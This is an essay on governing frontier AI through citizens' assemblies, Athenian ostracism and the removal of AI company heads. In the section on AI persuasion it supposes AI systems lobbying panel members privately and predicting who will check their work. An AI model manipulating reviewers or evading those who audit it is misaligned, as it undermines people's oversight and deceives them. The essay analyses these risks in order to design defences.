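These are an organiser's figures, and the assembly's share of the credit is uncertain. In *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote information integrity*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described the members' views only as "important references" for policy. The public was already angry about fraud. The anti-fraud bills passed in two months without much debate, a sign of broad consensus according to a Taipei Times article (2024), which described as surprising the government's plan to wait until the next year to implement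 them. Taiwan does show that an assembly can fit into the legislative calendar when a minister already wants to act.

The assemblies elsewhere have achieved less. The 40 Swiss members met for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and limits on autonomous decisions by AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the results as a "compass for policymakers", who don't have to follow them. In Ireland, a patients' organisation convened a jury of 24 on AI in healthcare between September and December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee has since called for a full citizens' assembly on AI, first in a report summarised in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee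 on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. It repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AI companies have run their own exercises, but none has yet bound itself to obey a panel it doesn't control. The political theorist Hélène Landemore lists several of these exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. OpenAI funded ten teams to try out ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support. A small team at Anthropic, with a few outside experts, wrote the new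 constitution for its models that the company published in January 2026.

### Proposals to put citizens in charge

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for having randomly chosen citizens oversee AI. More detailed proposals followed in 2026. In the most concrete, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, drawn at random to represent the country and serving for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The candidates would come from AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. Any developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen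 constitutions. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would vet the briefing material, analyse the candidates and ask for a review if capabilities changed.

Unlike most assemblies, this council would make decisions with money attached, but the companies could decline the contracts, and the council could choose only from the options it received. The risk, as in Florence, is that others control those options. If the developers and their allies supplied most of the serious candidate constitutions, and CAISI screened out the awkward ones, a randomly selected council might choose freely among documents that all suited the industry. A petition route helps, though a developer with hundreds of millions of users could quickly gather 100,000 signatures. The council would also have no say over the company's weights, compute or ownership. Its influence on how models behave would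 be valuable, but a developer could follow an excellent constitution and keep growing.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) asks which tasks in governing AI suit ordinary citizens. Deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept suits them because it needs no technical diagnosis and benefits from slow thought. They are not suited to investigating a technical incident, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether institutions had acted legitimately.

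This division is sensible, but conduct is hard to review. To judge whether a developer was right to keep running a model after a warning, members would need to know what the warning was and what the engineers knew. Some of that information would be as dangerous to share after the incident as during it.

Other proposals are global. Landemore wants companies to consult the public through their chatbots within months, followed by online deliberation between people, and then local and national assemblies that feed into a global one. The resulting constitution for AI would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), from September, addresses a problem that the heads of several AI companies had just acknowledged: each might be willing to slow down if it could trust its rivals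 to do so too. Outside evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but rivals may not believe evaluators engaged by the company itself. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to act as a witness that everyone can trust. That may reassure the public, but a rival government would probably still want its own inspectors.

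### Secrets, experts and deadlines

The most important facts about frontier AI are usually secret. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence before publication, so a citizens' assembly that deliberates in public would probably see little such evidence.

Random selection and secrecy can coexist, though. A US federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who may sit for up to 18 months and are forbidden by law to reveal what they hear. A similar panel could look at a developer's internal test results. But prosecutors control the evidence a grand jury hears, and grand juries rarely reject their cases. Federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases in 2010, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. A panel that heard only from a developer and a friendly agency might defer to them just as readily.

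Every proposal here depends on experts, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies or used to. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the training material. It would be safer to have the company present its case, let an opponent with the same access challenge it, and allow the panel to call its own witnesses. Civil courts already work this way, and in *Musk v. OpenAI* a jury heard a dispute over a frontier developer. This format works better for narrower questions, because citizens can decide whether a company broke a promise more easily than they can design a test for dangerous capabilities.

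Slowness is a much bigger problem for long inquiries than for single verdicts. France's convention took about nine months. Frazier's constitutions would last two years unless CAISI intervened. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold in that time. Values change more slowly than models, so a list of principles could still be useful after two years even if a list of tests was not. For urgent decisions, a government could keep a pool of several thousand trained citizens and draw a panel from it within days, much as Athens drew jurors each morning from a pool of 6,000. The government would have to pay citizens for training they might never use.

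The lack of binding force is easier to fix, at least in principle. A legislature can say in advance that a regulator must follow a panel's verdict or publish its reasons for refusing, or that a measure will take effect unless parliament votes it down. France's convention had only a president's promise. But legislators rarely give away this much power, and an unelected panel that could shut down a company's research would face serious legal challenges. It might be easier to let a panel trigger an investigation or a vote than to let it impose the remedy.

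### When AI can argue with the panel

AI persuasion threatens panels in a way Athens never had to plan for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. People rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and the debaters included four world champions. AI kept its lead after the debaters had eight hours of coaching against the same AI, but the coached debaters tied with it when it was limited to human speed and message length.

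The advantage apparently came from making more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. People couldn't tell which persuaders were making false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Among people who opposed the policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. If 40% of a panel's members favoured a company, every opponent had one such conversation and no supporter changed sides, those rates would raise support to about 69% with AI and to between 54% and 60% with humans, a majority in either case. The estimate is crude, because nobody in the experiment argued for the other side and panel members would hear both. Still, it suggests that the larger danger is private access to the members, since an AI could talk to all of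 them every evening, while human lobbyists can talk to only so many people.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel could therefore delay its final vote, but a long delay also leaves time for more conversations with AI, and the study measured the effect of only one conversation. For a narrow question, short sittings without phones would be safer, and so would drawing the panel at the last minute. A late draw can also make it harder for an AI system to predict who will check its work.

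This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The Swiss members deliberated without AI, but 70% of respondents to the survey beforehand had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. A member who goes home and asks a chatbot whether its maker is too powerful is consulting an interested party. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could sway public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Landemore's first stage is especially exposed to such influence, since the companies' own models would ask the questions and summarise the answers. She acknowledges that a few companies would control the process, and proposes that several models check one another and human assemblies revise the result.

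AI can also help a panel by translating, summarising and finding points of agreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that people validate its output, that it offer several options rather than one recommendation, and that members be free not to use it. If the panel is judging an AI developer, it also seems necessary to exclude models made by that developer or by a rival that would gain from the verdict. Because so few companies are at the frontier, the organisers might have to use an open-weight model a few months behind the best, running on their own machines.

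## How Athens voted one person into exile

The Athenians used ostracism to deal with men whose power came from wealth, military success or skill at speaking. The lotteries that filled most Athenian offices could do little about such men. The Athenians could ostracize someone every year, but they exiled only nine to fifteen people in the roughly ninety years between the law's introduction and its last use.

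### The procedure

Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC, left a detailed account of the process, which Salamanca (2023), in *Pruning of the People*, quotes in translation. Together with other ancient evidence, it gives these steps:

1. Once a year, in winter, the presiding officer asked the Assembly whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody named a target or made a speech. Citizens voted by show of hands, and a simple majority decided.
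2. If the answer was yes, about two months passed before the next vote. People could argue in private about whom to remove, but there was no official debate.
3. Officials fenced off the main square, leaving ten entrances for the ten tribes. Each voter brought a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with the name of the man he wanted to remove scratched on it, and handed it in with the writing face down. There was no list of candidates.
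4. Magistrates counted the potsherds. If there were at least 6,000, they sorted them by name, and the man with the most votes had to go, even if most voters had named somebody else.
5. He had ten days to settle his affairs and leave. He stayed away for ten years but kept his property and its income, and his family could remain in the city. Afterwards he returned with all his rights.

Ancient writers disagree about what the figure of 6,000 votes meant. The biographer Plutarch, writing around AD 100, took it as the minimum total cast, while Philochorus seems to have meant 6,000 votes against one man. *For Themistocles of Phrearrhioi, on Account of Honour* (Barbato 2021) favours Plutarch's reading, partly because the surviving potsherds show votes scattered among many names. The historian Marek Węcowski thinks there was no minimum. A 2023 review of his book *Athenian ostracism and its original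 purpose* in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* finds that theory too speculative.

If Plutarch was right that the minimum was 6,000 votes in total, it guaranteed a large turnout but not broad agreement on whom to remove. Sickinger (2017), in *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora*, describes a deposit of more than 150 potsherds from the mid-480s with five different names on them. If 6,000 voters had split almost evenly among five men, 1,201 votes would have been enough to exile one of them.

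### The known cases

*Conflict, democracy and voter choice* (Tridimas, 2016) lists ten ostracisms, with approximate dates from the historian Sara Forsdyke. "Tyrants" here means Peisistratus, who seized sole power in 546 BC, and his son Hippias, who lost it in 510.

| Year BC | Man exiled | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 487 | Hipparchus | Relative of the former tyrants |
| 486 | Megacles | Supposed friend of the tyrants |
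| 485 | Name unknown | Supposed friend of the tyrants |
| 484 | Xanthippus | Reason unclear; recalled early |
| 482 | Aristides | Opposed spending on a navy; recalled early |
| 471 | Megacles again | Some historians doubt this one |
| 470 | Themistocles | Later condemned for treason; died in the Persian Empire |
| 461 | Cimon | Favoured Sparta and resisted a democratic reform; recalled early |
| 442 | Thucydides, son of Melesias (not the historian) | Rival of Pericles |
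| 416 | Hyperbolus | Allegedly the victim of a secret pact |

Other historians count differently. Węcowski accepts twelve cases as near certain and two more as probable.

Ostracism was a mild penalty that let exiles keep their citizenship and property, so Athens could reverse it quickly. In 480 BC, with a Persian invasion approaching, the Athenians recalled Xanthippus and Aristides before the naval battle of Salamis. They soon elected Xanthippus general, and Aristides fought the Persians. The outcome was worse with Themistocles, who went to Argos and later took refuge with the Persians he had helped to defeat.

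Removing one powerful man can leave another with nobody to oppose him. Pericles gained the most from a single vote. After the Athenians voted to exile his rival Thucydides, Pericles won election as general fifteen years in a row.

### What ostracism was for

Most historians credit the ostracism law to Cleisthenes, the aristocrat whose reforms of about 508 BC laid the foundations of Athenian democracy. But the Athenians did not exile anyone under it for another twenty years, so any explanation of its purpose has to account for both the delay and the later exiles.

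One explanation for ostracism is that it guarded against tyrants. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, probably by a student of Aristotle, traces the law to suspicion of powerful men, because Peisistratus had been a popular leader and a general before he became tyrant. *The Origin and Purposes of Ostracism* (Kagan, 1961) argues that Cleisthenes aimed the law at Hipparchus, who led the tyrants' remaining supporters. Cleisthenes needed those supporters against Sparta, so he couldn't destroy their party, but he could threaten its leader. In Kagan's view, the threat worked for twenty years without a vote. Hipparchus cooperated, and held high office in 496. Then the Persians tried and failed to restore Hippias in 490, which discredited the tyrants' friends, and Themistocles used ostracism to remove Hipparchus and other rivals one by one.

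Critics of the view that ostracism was meant to prevent tyranny point out that Athens already had laws against would-be tyrants, with penalties as harsh as death. But a court needs an offence, and ostracism could remove a man before he committed one. The lack of early evidence is a stronger objection. Barbato finds no fifth-century BC source that explicitly connects ostracism with tyranny, and Kagan infers the bargain between Cleisthenes and Hipparchus from their later careers.

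Martin Ostwald thought ostracism let citizens choose between policies. The Assembly voted on policy all the time, but nothing stopped a defeated leader from raising the same issue again. In the late 480s Themistocles wanted to spend the revenue from newly discovered silver on warships, and Aristides kept opposing him. Once Aristides was exiled, Themistocles could build the fleet. Ostwald's view fits several of the best-known cases, though Forsdyke objects that settling policy was the Assembly's job. Kuokkanen, in *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens*, repeats another historian's objection that a vote available only once a year was an odd way to resolve a sudden conflict.

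Forsdyke explains ostracism as a replacement for an older kind of exile. In the sixth century, aristocrats who won a struggle for power drove out whole factions, and the exiles came back to fight, sometimes with foreign help. Cleisthenes had fled with 700 families when the Spartans intervened on behalf of his rival Isagoras. Under the new law, only one man had to leave, for a limited time, and the citizens, not the winning faction, chose him. Forsdyke thinks the yearly vote also reminded aristocrats that the people now controlled exile.

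The best explanation for such a mild penalty is that a man with a family and a fortune in Athens had good reason to wait ten years instead of returning with an army. It is harder to show that ostracism prevented much violence. Around the time of Cimon's exile, somebody murdered Ephialtes, the reformer Cimon had opposed.

Barbato starts from the comments that some voters added to their potsherds. One voted against Themistocles "on account of honour", and several complained about Megacles's horses, an expensive aristocratic hobby. Another told Cimon to take his sister Elpinice and go away, apparently because of rumours of incest. Barbato concludes that the Athenians were policing honour by exiling men who claimed more respect than democratic equality allowed and men whose behaviour seemed to disgrace the city.

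The explanation based on honour accounts for complaints that have little to do with tyranny or policy. But Kuokkanen notes that only a small percentage of the roughly 10,500 potsherds from the two main excavations carry any message. We also can't learn from those messages what Cleisthenes intended. And if both excessive success and disgraceful behaviour count as matters of honour, it is hard to think of an ostracism that wouldn't fit the explanation.

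Forsdyke, Ostwald and Barbato partly explain different things. Forsdyke's explanation fits the design of the law, Ostwald's fits what leaders used it for, and Barbato's is closest to what individual voters wrote. Cleisthenes may have had one purpose and later voters several others. Voters didn't have to give a reason, so the procedure couldn't limit them to the original purpose.

### Aristotle on power out of proportion

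In *Politics*, Aristotle defended ostracism on grounds that don't require the exile to have done anything wrong. Democracies aim at equality, he argued, so they banish people who have too much influence because of their wealth, friends or other political strength. He compared democracies to a painter who won't give a figure an oversized foot, however beautiful, and a choirmaster who won't admit a singer who is louder or better than the rest.

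Aristotle also retold a story about the tyrant Periander. Another tyrant sent a messenger to ask Periander for advice. Periander said nothing to the messenger, but cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. The other tyrant understood that he should remove the leading men of his city. Aristotle thought that oligarchies and democracies needed the same policy, and that great powers treated weaker cities in much the same way.

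Aristotle thought ostracism rested on "a kind of political justice" where someone's superiority was beyond dispute, but that cities had used it for factional ends instead of the common good. He thought it would be better for lawmakers to design the state so that it never needed such a remedy. Barbato points to a later, more practical passage that advises giving people small honours for a long time or great ones briefly, using the law to stop anyone from gaining exceptional power through friends or money, and resorting to exile only when that fails.

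Aristotle's argument applies to a frontier AI developer, which can outgrow the institutions around it just by building better models. But he made an exception for a person of outstanding virtue, whom he thought everyone else should gladly obey as a king. A company that believed itself the most responsible developer could claim the same exception, and outsiders would have little way to check that claim.

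The French political writer Benjamin Constant rejected ostracism in 1819, after some of his contemporaries tried to introduce it in France. As Salamanca explains, Constant held that nobody should lose their home, trade and family unless a court had convicted them under a law that made exile the penalty. Athens let exiles keep their property, but that doesn't resolve his objection. The objection is strongest against measures that target a person, and much weaker against those that target an office or a company's market share.

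### Why a leader would accept the rule

Ostracism could work only if powerful men preferred it to fighting. Tridimas models that choice for a politician like Cleisthenes, who could write the rules but also had ambitions of his own. If the politician fights for power and loses, he loses all his income. If he takes part in peaceful politics and loses a vote, or the citizens ostracise him, he gains no power but keeps most of his income. He prefers the peaceful rule when

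(*QF* − *P*(1 − *φ*))*R* + (1 − *w*(1 − *F*) − *P*(1 − *φ*) + *g* − *x*)*Y* > 0

The first part compares his chances of enjoying power under the two systems, and the second compares how much of his private income he can expect to keep. The table defines the symbols and gives two imaginary cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Even, costly fight | Cheap, almost certain victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Net benefit of holding power | 4 | 4 |
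| *Y* | Private income | 1 | 1 |
| *Q* | Chance of winning the Assembly vote | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *F* | Chance of avoiding ostracism | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *w* | Share of income that exile would cost him | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *x* | Cost of peaceful politics, as a share of income | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *P* | Chance of winning a violent struggle | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *φ* | Share of income and benefits that violence destroys | 0.3 | 0.05 |
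| *g* | Cost of fighting, as a share of income | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| | **Result** | **1.23** | **−1.78** |

In the even fight, *QF* is 0.45 and *P*(1 − *φ*) is 0.35. The first part of the formula is 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 and the second is 0.83. The total is 1.23, so he accepts the rule. In the other case, *P*(1 − *φ*) rises to 0.9025. The first part becomes −0.4525 × 4 = −1.81 and the second is about 0.03. The total is −1.78, so he fights.

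A rule like ostracism has to be in place before a powerful actor can expect to win without it. Cleisthenes had good reason to accept it because his family had suffered in earlier conflicts and, after the defeat of Isagoras, he was popular enough to feel safe from being ostracized.

The losses from fighting also matter a great deal. If they were as large as in the even fight, this politician would accept the rule until his chance of winning a struggle passed about 85%. If they were as small as in the other case, he would fight at anything above 57%. The risk of exile matters less, since in the even fight he would still accept the rule if he had a 65% chance of being exiled.

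The formula covers accepting the rule in advance. Obeying it after losing is harder, because the loser of the potsherd vote can no longer win power peacefully. In the even fight, he would keep an income of 0.8 by leaving but could expect 1.45 from violence. He would leave only if the vote had cut his chance of winning a fight to below about 31%.

In Athens it may well have done so. Ordinary citizens served as the city's heavy infantry, and Tridimas argues that counting their votes replaced fighting to find out which side was stronger. A man who lost the vote learned that many potential soldiers opposed him. If AI systems did most of a developer's work, losing a vote would be much weaker evidence of the developer's chances of resisting.

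### Why the Athenians rarely used it

Each year the Assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism, and it nearly always voted no. Tridimas's explanation is that different people decided this vote and the later potsherd vote on whom to exile. Perhaps 3,000 citizens came to an ordinary Assembly in the fifth century BC. The potsherd vote drew at least twice as many, including farmers from the countryside who had little work in winter. A man whose vote tipped the Assembly towards holding an ostracism therefore couldn't expect to choose who was exiled.

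Suppose voters and leaders each have a position on a line from 0 to 1, and a voter's dissatisfaction with a leader is the square of the distance between their positions. Leader A is at 0.2, leader B is at 0.8, and the deciding voter in the Assembly is at 0.3.

- If B goes, A leads the city, and the voter's dissatisfaction is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01.
- If A goes, B leads the city, and it is (0.3 − 0.8)² = 0.25.
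- If both stay and win equally often, the city has in effect a leader at 0.5, and it is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04.

This voter will support an ostracism only if he is more than 87.5% sure that the larger crowd will banish B. A voter at 0.5 would oppose an ostracism even if he knew the result in advance, because he prefers having the two leaders balance each other to having either one alone. Tridimas suggests this may be why ostracism lapsed in the fourth century, when pay for attendance brought more people to the Assembly and made the result easier to predict.

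Leaders had their own reason to be cautious, because anyone who called for an ostracism might become its victim. Węcowski compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, the game theory problem in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Each leader would have liked to be rid of a rival, but all were safer if nobody tried. According to a review by Classics for All, Węcowski also stresses the two months between the votes, when politicians could negotiate. On this view, ostracism was rare because the threat of it made leaders compromise.

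BMCR calls this ingenious but doubts that Cleisthenes planned it, since showing how a law worked doesn't show why somebody proposed it. The rarity of ostracism is also ambiguous evidence, because a check that nobody uses may be an effective deterrent or just too risky to use. The five ostracisms of the 480s at least suggest that the threat was credible early on, but that is much less clear by the end of the century.

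### Prepared ballots and a suspected pact

Ostracism had no nominations or official campaign, which gave organised groups an advantage. In 1937 the archaeologist Oscar Broneer found about 190 potsherds with Themistocles's name on them in a well near the Acropolis. Only about fourteen people had written them. *Ostrakon of Themistokles Neokleos*, an excavation record from the American School of Classical Studies at Athens, describes the base of a drinking cup inscribed by writer A, and another of the School's records attributes a similar cup base to writer E.

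Somebody had evidently prepared ballots against Themistocles in bulk. The most obvious explanation is that his enemies made them to hand out on the day. But many Athenians couldn't write and relied on scribes, so the writers may have been meeting demand. The potsherds would have made up about 3% of the minimum turnout, enough to decide only a close vote. The handwriting revealed the bulk preparation, which is an advantage of making voters bring a physical ballot.

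Nicias, who wanted peace with Sparta, and Alcibiades, who wanted war, were the two leading politicians of the day. According to Plutarch, Hyperbolus pressed for an ostracism in the hope that one of these more powerful rivals would have to leave, but they secretly combined their followers and got rid of him instead. The Athenians were so angry at this misuse of the law that they never held another ostracism.

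A plurality rule makes such a deal attractive. If each leader controlled a quarter of 6,000 votes, together they could pick the victim unless all the other voters agreed on someone else. But the story may be false. Barbato notes that Plutarch gives conflicting versions, one with a politician called Phaeax in place of Nicias. The pact first appears in Theophrastus, who wrote long after the event. The historian Thucydides, who lived through it, mentions no deal and says that Hyperbolus was exiled because he was wicked and had brought shame on the city. Forsdyke also doubts that leaders could have steered so many voters.

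Even if there was no pact, the vote failed to settle the most important quarrel, the one between Nicias and Alcibiades. Both men stayed, and the following year Athens appointed them generals for an invasion of Sicily that ended in disaster. Kagan suggests that the end of ostracism may have helped opponents of democracy seize power in 411, but the defeat in Sicily explains this at least as well.

The Athenians never repealed the law on ostracism. Late in the fourth century the Assembly still decided each year whether to hold one, but citizens now used the courts against politicians they distrusted. A trial gave the accused a hearing, which Constant would have preferred, but it also favoured defendants who could pay for a good speech.

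### What went wrong in Syracuse

Syracuse, a Greek city in Sicily, adopted its own version of ostracism in about 454 BC, after a man named Tyndarides tried to make himself tyrant. Each voter wrote the name of the most powerful citizen on an olive leaf, and the man with the most votes went into exile for five years. The system became known as petalism, from the Greek word for leaf. It had no minimum number of votes, so even a small turnout was enough to exile someone.

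The historian Diodorus, writing about four centuries later, says that Syracuse's leading men began to fear exile and withdrew from public life. They looked after their estates and lived in luxury while demagogues took their place. Civil conflict grew worse, and within a few years the Syracusans repealed the law.

Diodorus may well have exaggerated both the virtue of the men who withdrew and the wickedness of those who replaced them. Barbato found in *Political Conflict in Diodorus Siculus* that Diodorus used the same group of "most respectable" citizens in eleven accounts of political conflict, usually to teach a moral lesson.

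The basic problem is still plausible, and in Tridimas's model the politicians who value power least would leave first. He assumes that a man enters politics only if he expects to end up with more than his private income. With the numbers used earlier, a politician who valued power at 4 would stay until his chance of exile reached about 86%, while one who valued it at 1 would withdraw at about 57%. A check that removes people too easily can therefore leave politics to those who want power most.

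## Removing the head of an AI company

Athenians could vote to expel any leading citizen from the city. The heads of AI companies are much harder to remove. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls most of the votes that could remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

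### Who can dismiss whom

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Many technology founders have changed this by creating shares with extra votes, which let them sell most of a company and still control it. All five frontier developers depart from the normal arrangement in some way.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its head | Who controls that decision |
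|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust that appoints four of the seven directors; the founders control the election of the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Google's management | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold about half the votes in its parent, Alphabet |
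| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's management | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 61% of Meta's votes |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's management | Elon Musk, who holds more than 82% of SpaceX's votes |

At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the head of the AI laboratory is an employee whom the parent company can replace at any time. Replacing that person would do little to limit whoever controls the parent.

OpenAI's foundation owns only 26% of the business, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), but if the company's directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, the foundation could replace them with people who would. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The chair of the safety committee, Zico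 Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The arrangement depends on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. If the structure lowered the price of a stock market flotation, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, because the board selects and oversees him, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. To remove him, it would have to persuade the four directors it appoints to outvote the other three, or replace them if they refused. That majority depends on keeping the seats filled. In early October 2026, one of the four was empty and the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops,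 2026).

Anthropic's securities filing later that month gives its seven founders joint control of one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that the seven founders' ordinary shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, it follows the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

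The founders may also be able to get round the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the trustees could probably remove Amodei against the wishes of outside investors, but the decision might not last if his co-founders and staff opposed it. Anthropic has also put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

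Musk is the hardest to remove. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect most of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes a clause under which only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds that majority. Boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even at companies that a founder dominates. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called SpaceX's clause "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

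Before SpaceX listed its shares, three large public pension investors asked it to drop any rule that made a chief executive's removal depend on his own consent (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). A week later SpaceX filed its plans with the clause intact, and in June investors bought $75 billion of its shares, a record until Anthropic's flotation, as CBS News reported. Investors have had little financial reason to refuse such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

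### Four days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. The directors could legally do this without consulting anyone because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did.

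The staff had no vote either, but the company was worth little without them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

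Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on the Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there, and Microsoft was ready to hire anyone who followed them. Because it already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to use its models, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI internally. The directors would then have been in charge of a nonprofit with valuable model weights but hardly anyone to work on them.

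By then the board had appointed two interim chief executives in three days. On 21 November it agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Stokel-Walker notes that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety.

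An ostracized Athenian could usually expect to lose a fight too, because many citizens had voted against him. Only four directors had voted to remove Altman, and the staff's letter showed that they were the weaker side. The directors might have done better with a successor ready, Microsoft's support and a fuller explanation, since their vague statement gave employees little reason to back them.

If AI systems did most of the research, a staff revolt would threaten a board less, but a chief executive who defied the board would also need the staff less.

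### Musk v. OpenAI

Courts rarely remove company directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a judge can do so only after a felony conviction or an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal to the company, and only to prevent irreparable harm.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a rival, sued in federal court in California in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable mission he had helped to fund. He asked the judge to remove both men, undo OpenAI's restructuring and order the payment of up to $134 billion. In May 2026 an advisory jury, whose findings guide the judge but do not bind her, found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

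The verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had broken their promises, and that question will stay open unless Musk succeeds on appeal. Deadlines for filing lawsuits protect people from answering accusations after memories have faded. They work better for disputes about a single event than for disputes about a company's gradual change of purpose, where a broken promise may seem unimportant until the company has become powerful.

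Musk's case against OpenAI gave both sides a hearing, which Athens did not give the people it ostracized, but it took about 21 months to reach a verdict. It also showed how a rival can use the courts to seek the removal of a company's leaders. Musk may have had a real grievance, but his own AI company would have gained if the court had removed OpenAI's leaders and unwound its finances.

### What regulators can do to bankers and directors

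US bank regulators have the closest modern power to the one that an AI regulator would need. They can remove an officer from a bank and bar that person from the whole industry if they prove three things:

- **Misconduct:** the officer broke the law, breached a duty to the bank or took part in an unsafe practice.
- **Effect:** the bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the officer gained from the misconduct.
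- **Culpability:** the officer was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The officer can demand a hearing and then appeal to a court. In an emergency, regulators can suspend the officer before the hearing, though the officer can ask a court to lift the suspension. The law also prohibits a barred person from voting for a bank's directors without the regulators' approval. A similar law for AI companies would need the same rule, because a removed founder who still controlled the votes could install a loyal successor.

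Even this power can work slowly. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in 2016, after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. He accepted a lifetime ban from banking in 2020. Bank regulators also have examiners who work inside the largest banks all year and a century of experience judging what is unsafe, both of which an AI regulator would lack at first.

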